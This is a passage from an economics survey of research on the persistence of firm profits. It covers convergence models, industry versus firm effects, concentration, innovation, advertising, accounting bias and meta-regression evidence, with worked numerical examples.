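Economists associated with the University of Bamberg in Germany have studied firm size with a different model of profits. Mundt, Milaković and Alfarano (2014), in *Gibrat's Law Redux*, followed 522 US companies that existed throughout 1980–2011. They assume that all surviving firms move around the same average profit rate, m, with the same long-run spread, σ (sigma). Only the amount of yearly noise, D, differs between firms:

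change in profit = −(D / 2σ) · sign(profit − m) + √D · random shock

The sign function is 1 when profit is above m and −1 when it is below. Profit therefore returns toward the average at the same speed however far away it is, whereas in the standard equation it moves faster the further away it is. For the median firm, √D is 3.3 percentage points a year and σ is about 6 points, so profit moves back by roughly 1 point a year. A firm 10 points above the average would keep most of its excess for several years. The median half-life is about nine years, compared with less than a year in most firm-by-firm estimates of λ.

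Much of this difference arises because the Bamberg model assumes that all firms converge to a common average. In the standard equation, a firm that permanently earns 4 points more than the others has a p* of 4 and may have a low λ. The Bamberg model gives the firm no separate long-run level, so its lasting advantage can appear only as extremely slow convergence.

Mundt and colleagues found that larger firms had less yearly noise and therefore converged more slowly. A company with ten times the sales of another had about a third less noise, as measured by √D. The half-life is inversely proportional to D when σ is the same, so the larger company's half-life would be a little more than twice as long. The average profit rate was largely unrelated to size.

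Diversified firms also converged more slowly. The median D was 0.0018 for companies in one line of business and 0.0008 for those in four, which corresponds to half-lives of about 6 and 12 years. Capital-intensive firms, which have high assets relative to sales, also tended to converge more slowly. The rank correlations between noise and the diversification and capital measures are moderate, at 0.15 to 0.27 in absolute value.

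Because D determines both the noise and the pull towards the average, any firm with steady profits counts as slowly converging. Diversification steadies profits by averaging over several businesses, so it would lower D even if each business converged at the usual speed. The three characteristics also tend to occur together, but Mundt and colleagues tested them separately. Electricity, gas and sanitation companies, which make up 62 of the 522 firms, are often large and capital-intensive, but regulators also control the prices of many of them, which could steady their profits whatever their size.

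Oh (2019), in *Autonomy of profit rate distribution and its dynamics from firm size measures*, reached a different conclusion using data on 1,095 Japanese companies from 1971 to 2012. After controlling for fixed differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in the same year, Oh found that the noise and the other parameters of the model did not depend on changes in a firm's assets or sales.

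The two results are compatible. Mundt and colleagues compared large companies with small ones, while Oh asked whether profits behave differently when the same company grows. If large companies have persistent profits because of some older advantage, such as a trusted brand or a protected market, their profits will be more persistent than those of small companies, but growth alone will not make a company's profits more persistent. This explanation is a conjecture, because the countries studied also differ.

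### What a sample of survivors leaves out

The Bamberg studies of size include only long-lived companies, and so does the interaction model's sample of 156 American firms. In *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020) compared long-lived companies with shorter-lived ones, using 5,266 US firms between 1980 and 2012. They examined the average level and long-run spread of profits, but not the speed of convergence.

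Among firms with 10 to 25 years of data, larger and faster-growing ones with high market shares tended to be more profitable and to have steadier profits. Among firms with at least 26 years of data, neither the average nor the spread of profit rates was systematically related to size, growth, market share or industry concentration. Mundt and colleagues conclude that all firms that survive long enough have the same long-run profit rate, whatever their characteristics.

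This conclusion conflicts with Mueller's finding that survivors with large market shares settle at higher profits. The evidence for the conclusion is also weaker than it seems. If profits take nine years to lose half of a deviation, 33 years of data contain only a few independent swings, so a test will often fail to detect that a firm's long-run average is different. The tests still rejected the common average for 67 of 498 companies and the common spread for 53, when about 25 rejections of each would be expected if every company had the same values.

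Mundt and colleagues also suggest that characteristics such as size and market share may affect a company's chance of survival rather than its profits. A study restricted to survivors would miss this effect. It could find no benefit from a large market share even if many of the companies in its sample would not have survived without one.

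## Estimates of convergence speed industry by industry

Most studies of persistence compare a firm's profit with a norm for the whole economy. A firm can be above that norm because it does better than its direct competitors, because its whole industry is doing well, or for both reasons. The two kinds of excess profit may fade at different speeds, so some economists separate them.

### Two gaps instead of one

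The method splits a firm's deviation from the norm into two gaps:

firm − economy = (firm − industry average) + (industry average − economy)

If the norm is 6 percent, the industry average is 9 percent and the firm earns 15 percent, the firm's 9-point excess over the norm consists of its 6-point lead over the industry average and the industry's 3-point lead over the norm.

The gap between a firm's profitability and its industry's average closes when competitors copy a successful firm or a weak firm catches up. Mobility barriers should slow this process. The gap between an industry's average and the economy-wide average closes when firms enter a profitable industry or leave an unprofitable one, which Bain's entry barriers should slow. A cost that only one firm bears, such as human review of its AI systems, mainly affects the gap between that firm and its industry, whereas a cost that every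 firm in the industry bears affects the gap between the industry and the wider economy.

Suppose the first gap has a λ of 0.4 and the second a λ of 0.8. After three years, the firm in the example has 0.4 points left of its 6-point lead and 1.5 points left of the 3 it shared with its industry. A regression on the total deviation would average the two λs, weighted by each gap's share of the variance in profits. If industry gaps make up a tenth of that variance, the regression gives a λ of 0.44, which barely reflects how slowly industry profits adjust.

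Cubbin and Geroski (1987), in *The Convergence of Profits in the Long Run*, applied this split to 217 large British firms between 1951 and 1977. They found that in most industries, firms differed considerably in how their profits moved from year to year and in the level at which those profits settled. Using a single speed for all the firms in an industry is therefore a simplification, although a less severe one than using a single speed for the whole economy.

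### How much industries differ

*Industry difference in the persistence of firm-specific returns* (Waring, 1996) used American data to estimate how quickly profit differences between competitors narrow in each industry. The estimates covered almost the whole possible range, from industries where the differences hardly narrowed from one year to the next (λ close to 1) to industries where they disappeared within a year (λ of about 0).

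Waring concluded that earlier studies were misleading because they estimated one rate for all firms, which averaged over very different industries. Even a correct average can give a poor forecast. For example, suppose two industries have λs of 0.1 and 0.9, and a firm in each is 10 points ahead of its competitors. A forecast using the average λ of 0.5 would give each firm a lead of 0.3 points after five years. The actual leads would be almost zero and 5.9 points, an average of about 3 points.

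Estimates for industries are also more precise than estimates for single firms. The formula for the standard error of λ gives 0.22 for one firm with a λ of 0.5 and 15 years of data. Pooling 20 such firms reduces it to 0.05, if their yearly shocks are unrelated. Some of the spread between industries must still be noise. If 100 industries all had a λ of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05, the lowest and highest estimates would typically be about 0.37 and 0.63. Noise of that size could not produce a range from 0 to 1. But industries with only a few firms have noisier estimates, so they are the most likely to have the highest and lowest estimates.

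As in the panel studies, a λ near 1 could reflect permanent differences between firms instead of slow convergence. In either case, a firm in such an industry keeps its relative profitability for a long time.

### Whether industry effects outlast firm effects

Theory suggests that the second gap should close more slowly than the first. A competitor that already has factories, suppliers and customers can usually copy a successful product sooner than an outsider can build a business from nothing.

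McGahan and Porter (1999), in *The Persistence of Shocks to Profitability*, studied a large sample of American companies between 1981 and 1994. They separated changes in profit into parts that came from the industry, the parent company, and the business itself. The industry part lasted longer than either of the others. Hui, Nelson and Yeung found the same for company earnings, and also found that share prices do not fully reflect this difference in persistence.

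The main evidence against this pattern comes from Spain. *The persistence of abnormal returns at industry and firm levels* (Bou and Satorra, 2003) studied 4,931 large firms in 342 industries from 1995 to 2000. It left out firms that operated in more than one industry, so the parent company's influence should not matter. Its model splits each gap into a permanent component and a temporary one that fades at the rate λ. The model also allows for noise that affects a firm for only one year, such as a breakdown or an accounting error.

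Bou and Satorra fitted both gaps with a λ of 0.744 and found no reason to reject equal speeds. The half-life is 2.3 years, much longer than in most firm-by-firm studies, partly because they removed one-year noise. In their simpler model, which did not separate firms from industries, λ was 0.72 and the noise made up very roughly a seventh of the variance in profits. Leaving it in would have lowered that estimate to about 0.6.

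The table shows how they divided the variance in profit rates, apart from the noise. The shares are calculated from their estimates.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Firm against its industry, temporary | 50.5 | 70.5% |
| Firm against its industry, permanent | 13.9 | 19.4% |
| Industry against the economy, temporary | 4.1 | 5.7% |
| Industry against the economy, permanent | 3.2 | 4.5% |

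Differences between competitors account for about nine-tenths of the variation, which helps explain why equal speeds fitted so well. The temporary industry component is less than 6 percent of the total, so the data contain little information about how fast it fades, and a test could easily miss a difference in speed.

The estimates also agree with McGahan and Porter more than the single λ suggests. About 44 percent of the variation between industries is permanent, compared with 22 percent of the variation between firms in the same industry. An industry's gap would therefore have a correlation of 0.57 with its gap five years later, while the correlation for a firm's gap within its industry would be only 0.39. Industry differences last longer in Spain too, but in the model this is because their permanent component is larger, not because λ is higher.

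Six years of data cannot separate these explanations well. A component with a λ of 0.9 still has 59 percent of its original size after five years, so part of it could easily appear in the estimates as a permanent difference. McGahan and Porter had 14 years of data, so their evidence on speed is stronger, and their finding that industry effects last longer is more convincing. However, those effects account for only a small part of the differences in profit between firms.

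### Concentration and the stability of profits

Industry characteristics such as concentration could affect either gap. In 1963, Stigler predicted that firms entering and leaving competitive industries would keep changing which industries earned the most, while unusually profitable monopolistic industries would be able to keep their position for a long time.

Gort and Singamsetti (1976), in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, tested this with data on 507 American manufacturers. They measured concentration by the combined share of an industry's eight largest firms. For a firm in several industries, they weighted each industry by the share of the firm's employees who worked there.

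They first found that industry membership explained only 7 to 18 percent of the variance in the level of profits relative to assets, after adjusting for the number of industries. Defining industries more narrowly did not raise this share, which is similar to the 10 percent that Bou and Satorra's estimates imply. Industry concentration also made little difference. Between 1966 and 1970, operating income averaged 15.8 percent of assets for the 20 percent of firms in the most concentrated industries and 15.9 percent for the rest.

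To measure stability, Gort and Singamsetti calculated the correlation between firms' profit rates in every pair of years from 1961 to 1970. Profit rates in 1961 had a correlation of 0.75 with those in 1962, but only 0.25 with those in 1970. They also estimated how much the correlation fell with each additional year between the two dates. A smaller fall means firms' relative profits are more stable. In the table, a specialised firm is one with at least half its employees in its main industry.

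| Profit measure | Concentrated, all firms | Concentrated, specialised | Other industries, all firms | Other industries, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income plus interest, relative to assets | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| Operating income, relative to assets | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.063 |

The correlation fell more slowly in concentrated industries on both measures, as Stigler predicted. The difference was largest among specialised firms, whose profits depend most on a single market. For these firms, the correlation for operating income fell by 0.040 a year in concentrated industries and by 0.063 elsewhere.

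In the same figures, the effect of diversification seems to depend on the industry. Specialised firms outside the concentrated group had less stable profits than the average firm, probably because they could not offset a bad year in one market with a good year in another, but those within the group had more stable profits. Gort and Singamsetti argue that diversifying takes a firm partly out of the market that made its profits distinctive, and that in the concentrated group this matters more than the averaging of temporary shocks.

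This evidence does not prove that concentration raises λ, because permanent differences between firms also keep the correlation high. If they make up a share s of the variance in profits, the correlation after n years is

s + (1 − s) · λⁿ

A larger s therefore slows the fall in the correlation even if λ stays the same. For operating income, the fall for all firms was about 23 percent smaller in concentrated industries. Raising s from 20 to 38 percent would produce the same difference with λ unchanged. The result is also imprecise because the concentrated group had only about 100 firms and the correlations come from overlapping pairs of years. It agrees with the positive effect of concentration on λ that Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found, but it shares their estimate's main weakness.

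### Exit barriers

Stability without higher average profits is puzzling. If entry barriers let high profits last in concentrated industries, and firms can leave freely when profits are low, average profits should be higher there. Gort and Singamsetti proposed that the same industries also have high exit barriers. Specialised machinery and skills are hard for an outsider to acquire and hard to use for anything else. A steelmaker with a blast furnace, for example, faces few new competitors but has little choice except to keep making steel when demand falls.

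High and low profits would then both last longer, and average profit would not necessarily rise. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner also estimated that concentration prolonged deviations in both directions. Concentration may therefore not protect a firm whose costs have risen above those of its competitors. It may keep new rivals out, but it can also keep the firm's capital in a business that no longer earns a normal return.

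Gort and Singamsetti did not measure exit barriers, so their explanation is a conjecture. They also considered other explanations for the absence of higher profits: companies might compete hard even when there are few of them, or they might charge high prices but waste the proceeds or pass them on to their workers. Neither accounts for the greater stability. The Bank of England found that high profitability lasts longer than low profitability in every industry. This is some evidence against a fully symmetrical effect, since entry and exit barriers of equal strength should make both last equally long.

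### More recent evidence on whole industries

*Profit rate dynamics in US manufacturing* reports some convergence between industries from 1987 to 2015, but attributes it to two industries that lost their unusually high profits. If capital had generally flowed from less profitable to more profitable industries, it should have affected many more of them.

Fabbri, Fiaschi and Ricci (2026), in *The Invisible Hand as an Emergent Property*, used accounts from more than 750,000 firms in 14 EU countries, grouped into 680 sectors. Between 2018 and 2023, the sectors' returns on equity (profits relative to the owners' capital) moved closer together, but their labour productivity did not. Fabbri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that capital moves between sectors much faster than workers do.

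Their data do not track these movements of capital directly. They cite separate evidence that half of American manufacturers change their product mix within five years, which would let capital move between sectors without any new firms. Their sample includes only firms with data for the whole period, which includes the pandemic, and the pandemic affected some sectors far more than others.

Their main contribution is a model of what determines the speed. Firms look only at current profits and move towards sectors where these are higher. Moving is costly, and the cost rises with the square of the speed, so each firm chooses

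speed = (profit gained per step towards a better sector) / χ

Here χ (chi) measures how costly it is to move. As firms arrive in a sector, profit per firm falls. If total spending and conditions in other sectors stay the same, a 1 percent increase in the number of firms lowers it by about

1 / (σ(1 − β) + β) percent

σ measures how readily consumers switch between the products of different sectors, and β is the percentage by which a firm's output rises when it employs 1 percent more labour. If β is 0.7, 10 percent more firms lower profit per firm by about 7 percent when σ is 2 and by about 4 percent when σ is 5. When consumers switch easily, a small price cut attracts customers from other sectors, so the newcomers do less harm to the firms already there.

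These two quantities correspond to the two parts of Geroski's model. A high χ, like a low φ, means that few firms respond to high profits, and a high σ, like a low γ, means that those that do respond have little effect. An industry can therefore keep high profits for a long time even if its products have close substitutes elsewhere.

Neither study's evidence of narrowing is an estimate of λ. Suppose each industry's gap has a λ of 0.6 and new shocks have a standard deviation of 4 points a year. The spread between industries then settles at a standard deviation of 5 points, even though every industry loses 40 percent of its gap each year. If the standard deviation of the shocks falls to 3 points, the spread falls to 3.75 points and the industries seem to converge, but λ has not changed.

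The European model also treats all firms in a sector as identical, so it cannot explain how quickly a firm with higher costs than its competitors would lose ground or recover. Such differences between firms in the same industry accounted for most of the variation in Spanish profits.

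## Studies of R&D, patents and brands

Several economists have tried to explain profit differences between competitors by what individual firms create, especially new products, patents and brands. Innovators tend to stay more profitable than other firms. This can happen because rivals cannot copy one of their products for many years, or because they launch new products as fast as rivals copy the old ones. Only the first case is an example of slow convergence.

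### One protected product or a run of new ones

Roberts (2001), in *Innovation and firm-level persistent profitability*, pointed out that the usual monopoly explanation treats a firm and its product as the same thing. The difference between them matters for firms that keep replacing old advantages with new ones, as in Wiberg's account of R&D.

Suppose one firm has a single product that earns it 5 points above the norm, and imitators erode this excess with a λ of 0.9. A second firm launches a product every year, and each product adds 2.5 points, which imitators erode with a λ of 0.5. The second firm also earns 5 points above the norm, because each launch replaces the 2.5 points it has just lost.

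| Year | One protected product | New product every year | Launches stop after year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

In the standard equation, the firm with the protected product has a high λ and a p* of zero, while the serial innovator has a moderate λ and a p* of 5. The serial innovator looks safer as long as it keeps innovating. If it launched a product only every second year, its average excess profit would fall to 2.5 points.

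Roberts (1999), in *Product innovation, product–market competition and persistent profitability in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, found that drug companies kept their profits above those of competitors by innovating often. He found no link between lasting profits and a company's ability to avoid competition, even though patents protect drugs from copying and so seem to make pharmaceuticals the most likely industry to have long-lived profits from a single product. One possible reason is that a patent stops others from making the same drug but not from patenting a better one, as Lichtenberg and Philipson (2002) explain.

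### British firms with major innovations

Developing new products may also teach a company to adopt technology quickly and respond to customers, which would make it more profitable even in years without a new product. Geroski and Machin (1993) tested this idea in *Innovation, Profitability and Growth Over the Business Cycle*, using data on 539 large British companies. They counted a company as an innovator if it had produced at least one innovation between 1972 and 1983 that appeared on a list of major innovations compiled at the University of Sussex. They estimated separate profit equations for innovators and non-innovators for 1976–83, measuring profit as a percentage of sales.

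| | 98 innovators | 441 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Half-life | 0.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Average firm-specific constant | 3.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Combined year effects, 1980–82 | −1.3 points | −2.9 points |

Innovators' profits converged faster than other firms' (a lower λ), but to a higher long-run level (p*). Their average profit margin was about 1 percentage point higher, mainly because of the firm-specific constants, which capture a firm's stable characteristics. Their profits also fell less in the recession of the early 1980s.

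The coefficients of the same equation imply that a single innovation raised the profit margin by only 0.23 points in the year it appeared, about 0.2 points five years later and about 0.1 points the year after that. The effect was small in the years between and almost zero from the eighth year on. The yearly effects add up to 0.6 points, which Geroski and Machin call the long-run effect, but a firm would have to produce an innovation every year to keep its margin 0.6 points higher.

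Firms in the sample produced at most about 400 of the listed innovations in twelve years, or roughly one per innovating firm every three years. If each one added 0.6 points to a firm's margin, innovations would account for only about 0.2 points of the 1-point difference in margins.

Estimates of the direct effect vary. The estimate in an earlier version of a companion study was 1.57 points per innovation, which would explain about half the difference. In the published version, *The Profitability of Innovating Firms*, Geroski, Machin and van Reenen (1993) report that a major innovation directly added about £2.1 million to profits over seven years at 721 British companies. They estimate that the indirect effects of being an innovator may be up to three times as large. In *Innovation and Competitive Advantage*, Geroski (1995) found fairly weak effects on performance in a sample of 440 firms.

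Timing also suggests that most of the innovators' advantage did not come from individual products. The number of innovations in the sample fell from 45 in 1979 to 7 in 1983, but the innovators' advantage in profit margins grew from 0.8 percentage points in 1976 to 1.8 in 1982. Delayed profits from earlier innovations could explain little of this increase. Even the 45 innovations of 1979, spread over 98 firms, would have added only about 0.1 points to the average margin five years later.

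It is less clear that innovation caused the lasting difference. The innovators' average market share was almost five times that of the other firms. Geroski and Machin control for market share, but they suggest in a note that the firm-specific constants may measure mobility barriers. A firm could have had a protected position first and innovated because it could afford to. The list includes only commercially successful innovations, so the estimates overstate the return to innovative effort as a whole.

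### Firms that keep patenting

Cefis (1999), in *Persistence in Profitability and in Innovative Activities*, followed 82 British manufacturers from 1978 to 1991. Each year, she grouped them by whether their profit margin was above the sample average and whether they had applied for a patent that year. She then calculated how often firms had crossed the average after one, five and ten years.

| Years later | Fell below average: no patent | Fell below average: patent | Rose above average: no patent | Rose above average: patent |
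|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 32% | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 42% | 21% | 26% | 38% |

Patenting made little difference after one year. After ten years, however, highly profitable firms that had not applied for a patent at the start were twice as likely as patenting firms to have fallen below the average. Patenting firms that started with low profits were also more likely to have recovered than non-patenting ones.

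The recoveries from low profits matter because slow convergence would have prolonged low profits too. Cefis's formula for converting such percentages into a λ gives 0.76 for firms without a patent and 0.75 for firms with one, based on the one-year figures. The two groups therefore converge at practically the same speed, but if those percentages stayed constant, patenting firms would spend 56 percent of their time above the average and the others 44 percent. So patenting seems to go with a higher long-run profit level (p*), as in Geroski and Machin's sample.

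The ten-year difference is imprecise. The published proportions imply that the 21 percent is 7 of 34 cases, and many of those cases must be the same companies counted from successive starting years. The sample also contains only survivors, which had filed an average of 60 patent applications each, compared with 14 in the random sample of 600 firms they came from.

A later study, Cefis and Ciccarelli's *Profit Differentials and Innovation* (2005), covered more firms (267 British manufacturers) but only five years (1988 to 1992). It found that the effect of innovation on profits gradually faded, and that the profit gap between innovators and non-innovators was larger for firms that innovated persistently. Like Roberts's findings on drug companies, this suggests that lasting high profits come from a run of new products rather than one protected product.

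### Spending on research

Many companies do research without applying for patents, so Wiberg used R&D spending instead. His sample was 293 large listed companies in 14 European countries between 1984 and 2004. His firm-by-firm estimates of λ averaged 0.475, which implies a half-life of just under a year.

He then regressed profit on last year's profit and last year's R&D. When a firm spent an extra percentage point of its sales on R&D, its return on assets was about 0.25 points higher the next year. If the firm kept up the extra spending, the gain would grow to about 0.4 points. The estimate hardly changed when he let λ differ between industries.

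Wiberg found that R&D is associated with a higher level of profit, which a run of new products could explain. He concludes that R&D makes profits more persistent, but his regression does not test whether R&D changes λ. Testing that would require including the product of R&D and last year's profit, as in the interaction model.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The coefficient on R&D falls from 25 with a one-year lag to 18 with two years and 14 with three. Wiberg sees this as a sign that high profits also pay for more research, although research whose benefits fade would produce the same pattern. Another problem is that only 4 companies reported R&D in 1984, compared with 81 in 2004. The number of observations shows that he must have entered zero for the others, so a company that started to disclose its research would seem to have started doing it.

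Anagnostopoulou and Levis (2006), in *R&D and Performance Persistence*, studied how consistently 2,182 listed British companies grew between 1990 and 2003. They counted how many firms achieved above-median growth for up to five years in a row. Only 5.2 percent had above-median sales growth for five straight years, not much more than the 3.1 percent expected if each year were a coin toss.

Across the whole market, firms without R&D grew more consistently than firms with it. But among information technology, pharmaceutical and general industrial companies, those that spent heavily on research usually had the most consistent growth in sales and gross income. Anagnostopoulou and Levis conclude that research helps where a firm's industry requires it. This would not show up in a comparison across the whole market, because some successful sectors, such as media and leisure, do little research.

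Earnings per share did not show the same consistency, except in general industries. Anagnostopoulou and Levis suspect this is because accountants deduct R&D before calculating earnings. But if R&D stays at the same fraction of sales, deducting it lowers earnings without necessarily lowering their growth. The explanation is more plausible if R&D grows faster than sales, and the median ratio of R&D to sales did rise from about 1.2 to just over 4 percent in the period. Heavy spenders may have needed more and more research to keep growing. Consistent growth does not establish that profits converge slowly, because a firm's sales can grow steadily while its profit rate falls to the norm.

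### Lasting brands and matched advertising

Advertising can build a brand that keeps its customers for years, or it can merely stop rivals from taking them. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, sell $100 million a year and spend $3 million on advertising. If both stopped advertising and kept their customers, each would earn $3 million more. But a firm that stopped alone would lose customers to the other, so both keep spending heavily indefinitely, and neither gains an advantage.

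If a firm cut its advertising while its rival carried on, how long its advantage lasted would depend on how quickly the effect of its past advertising faded. The published estimates that Mueller mentions range from 5 to 100 percent a year. At 5 percent, advertising keeps at least half its effect for more than 13 years, so a brand can give a firm a single lasting advantage. At 100 percent, nothing remains after a year, and a firm that must advertise again every year to hold its position is more like a serial innovator.

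Both kinds of customer may exist in the same market. *Physicians' Persistence and Its Implications for Their Response to Promotion* found that some doctors habitually prescribed the same drug and seemed to respond only to symposium meetings, while other doctors also responded to one-to-one sales visits. A drug company can therefore keep the habitual prescribers with little effort, but it has to keep promoting its drug to compete for the others. The habit may come from experience with the drug and not from advertising.

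Yeoh and Roth (1999), in *An empirical analysis of sustained advantage in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, found that spending on sales staff had a direct effect on lasting advantage between 1971 and 1989, while R&D had only an indirect one. But they measured advantage by new drugs and how much a company's treatments differed from others, not by profit. Their result also cannot show whether sales spending built an advantage that would last if the spending stopped.

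Investors seem to expect at least some lasting benefit from R&D and advertising. Marasco (2001), in *The Stock Market Returns to Disaggregated Intangible Investments*, treated past spending on both as assets and found that the stock market valued these more highly than physical assets. However, investors may be valuing products and campaigns that the company has yet to pay for.

Mueller found that advertising and patents raised profits only in combination with a large market share, which fits the idea that rivals match much of this spending. The negative coefficients on advertising and R&D in Gschwandtner's equation for 1980–99 also fit this idea, but the equation is too unreliable to provide much support.

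### How accounting makes steady spenders look profitable

Firms usually record R&D and advertising as immediate expenses, so their lasting value is missing from total assets. In Anagnostopoulou and Levis's British sample, only 3.3 percent of yearly company accounts recorded any development costs as an asset.

A hypothetical firm with factories worth $100 million starts spending $10 million a year on research. Each year's research loses its value evenly over five years. The firm always earns a true return of 8 percent, the competitive norm, on everything it owns.

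| Year | Recorded assets | Missing research assets | True profit rate | Reported profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 100 | 18 | 8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 24 | 8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 100 | 28 | 8% | 8.2% |
| 5 and later | 100 | 30 | 8% | 10.4% |

In the first year, the true profit is 8 percent of 110 million, or 8.8 million. The research has lost only 2 million of its value, but the firm deducts the full 10 million and so reports a profit of 0.8 million. By the fifth year, new spending replaces the value that research loses, so the reported profit of 10.4 million is correct, but the firm calculates its return by dividing that profit by 100 million instead of 130 million.

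From then on, the firm seems to earn 2.4 points above the norm every year, so a study would estimate a positive p* for a firm with no excess profit. In the first years, the gap to 10.4 percent would shrink each year to between half and three-quarters of its previous size. This would look like gradual convergence, although the true profit rate never changed.

For a firm that grows steadily, the reported rate is approximately

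reported rate = r + (r − g) · I/K

Here r is the true return, g is the yearly growth of the firm and its research, I is the value of the missing assets and K is the value of the recorded ones. With no growth, the reported rate in the example is 8 + 8 × 0.3 = 10.4 percent. Growth of 6 percent a year, about the rate at which total R&D grew in the British sample, reduces the overstatement from 2.4 to 0.6 percentage points. If research grows faster than the true return, the reported rate is too low.

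Geroski and Machin, and also Cefis, divided profit by sales. This does not solve the problem, because a firm with more capital tied up in research or brands needs a higher profit margin to earn the same return. Geroski and Machin cite work arguing that persistently high accounting profits still imply persistently high economic profits. The example shows that this inference fails when accounting profits are only moderately above normal. But for a firm that doesn't grow, a reported rate of 16 percent could correspond to a true rate of 8 percent only if the missing assets were as large as the recorded ones, which is more plausible for a drug company than for a steelmaker.

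The bias also affects research on intangible assets more generally. *Intangible resources, Tobin's q, and sustainability of performance differences* (Villalonga, 2004) found that firm-specific profits lasted longer in firms with more intangible resources. One measure of these resources was Tobin's q, a firm's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. If the accounts leave out a brand or a body of research, both q and the profit rate will be too high for as long as the firm maintains it. Investors also pay more for a firm whose profits they expect to last, so a high q may reflect persistent profits instead of explaining them. Villalonga's second measure, the q predicted from accounting data on intangibles, reduces this circularity. But neither measure shows whether the profits come from one protected asset or from a series of new ones.

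## Why the studies disagree

Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, compared 36 papers on persistent profits using a meta-regression, which treats each estimate from an earlier study as one observation. He mainly studied how much profits persist, not which firms' profits persist more. The studies behind such a comparison vary widely, and Hirsch cites work ranging from Mueller's book to papers on African banks and European dairies.

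### How much persistence, and how much selection

A meta-regression usually has this form:

reported λ = b₀ + b₁ · standard error + b₂ · study features + error

The features describe the data and the method, such as whether the data come from a developing country. The coefficient b₂ is the difference in reported λ associated with each feature.

The coefficient b₁ tests for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals prefer some results to others. Suppose the true λ is 0.3, but only estimates significantly above zero are published. A study with a standard error of 0.05 will almost always produce such an estimate, so the published average is 0.30. With a standard error of 0.2, only estimates above 0.39 are significant. About a third of estimates are that high, and they average 0.52. Selection therefore inflates imprecise estimates the most, so published estimates rise with their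 standard errors and b₁ is positive. IZA World of Labor's *Meta-regression analysis* describes selective reporting as common in economics and most estimates as too imprecise to detect effects reliably.

Hirsch found a "mediocre degree of persistence", meaning that abnormal profits fade, but not at once. The reported estimates varied more than sampling error would explain, which at first suggested a preference for significant results of either sign. The full meta-regression showed that the bias mainly favours results that indicate persistence and so contradict the model of perfect competition. The literature therefore probably overstates how long abnormal profits last. The bias from short records probably did not create this pattern, because short records lower the persistence estimate, λ, while raising its standard error.

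The country's status as developing or developed, the econometric approach, and the period significantly affected the estimates. None of these is a firm or industry characteristic. They help explain why one study reports a higher average λ than another, but not why two studies find opposite signs for concentration.

The choice of method affects the estimate even within a single data set. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner's estimate of λ fell when they gave each firm its own intercept.

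Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Gschwandtner cites Glen, Lee and Singh, who found average λs from 0.013 to 0.421 in seven emerging markets and competition that was, if anything, stronger than in advanced countries. In *Persistence of profits in the EU*, Eklund and Lappi studied about 4,700 firms in 18 countries between 1995 and 2013. They found some of the highest persistence in Greece and the Czech Republic and some of the lowest in Britain. But among the food producers that Gschwandtner and Hirsch studied, Britain had the highest average λ of five countries. A country's rank evidently also depends on the industry or the method.

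Selection can also affect the coefficients on characteristics. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner started with eight variables, each of which could affect α or λ, and kept only the significant ones. About one of those 16 possible effects would look significant by chance. Chance could explain the small positive effect of firm size on long-run profit, whose coefficient is 2.2 times its standard error, but not the result for concentration, whose coefficient is about twelve times its standard error.

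### The signs side by side

In the table, 0 means no significant effect and a blank means no result. Brackets mark a sign that holds only for some firms, periods, countries or versions of the regression, or that is significant only at the 10 percent level. Maury measured slow convergence without estimating a λ for each firm, as did Mundt and colleagues, but their results belong with the λs. Gschwandtner's column covers her four American periods and leaves out the unreliable twelve-variable equation.

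| Characteristic | λ: Gschwandtner | λ: Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner | λ: Yurtoglu | λ: Gschwandtner and Hirsch | λ: Maury | λ: Mundt and colleagues | p*: Mueller | p*: Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner | p*: Yurtoglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 0 | (+) | | 0 | + | | + | (−) | |
| Concentration | (+) | + | + | (+) | | | (−) | (+) | + |
| Entry barriers | | | | | 0 | | 0 | | |
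| Advertising | 0 | | | | | | + | | |
| R&D or patents | 0 | | | | | | (+) | | |
| Firm size | (+) | (−) | 0 | (+) | + | + | (−) | (+) | 0 |
| Diversification | | | | | | + | 0 | | |

Most of the conflicts are in the rows for market share, concentration and firm size. The other rows show fewer conflicts mainly because they have few entries. Maury's result for entry barriers, for example, conflicts with two studies outside the table, Kambhampati's on India and Goddard and colleagues' on banks, which both found that barriers slow convergence.

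Far more research examines the level of profits than the speed at which they converge. Capon, Farley and Hoenig (1990), in *Determinants of Financial Performance*, counted the signs of results in 320 studies published between 1921 and 1987. The relationship with profits was positive in 88 percent of tests for advertising, 87 percent for entry barriers, 81 percent for market share, 69 percent for concentration, 67 percent for R&D, 52 percent for size and 38 percent for diversification. Studies that reported many results have more weight in these percentages, and publication bias may have raised some of the percentages.

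### Speed or level

Some conflicts shrink once persistence (λ) and long-run profit (p*) are treated separately. Mueller found that concentration lowers long-run profit, while Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that it slows convergence. Both can be true of the same industry. Its few large firms may spend so much on advertising against each other that their profits settle low, while outsiders stay away and any departure from that level lasts a long time. This reconciles the findings only partly, because Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner also conclude that concentration raises long-run profit. In their estimates this effect works only through λ, so it applies to firms that settle above the norm and is close to zero for the average firm.

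The distinction also limits what the count by Capon and colleagues can show about speed. A characteristic that only raises λ prolongs profits both above and below a firm's long-run rate. If firms are equally likely to be above or below that rate, the two effects cancel, and a regression on profit levels does not detect the effect on λ, however strong it is. The 81 percent for market share is therefore evidence about p*.

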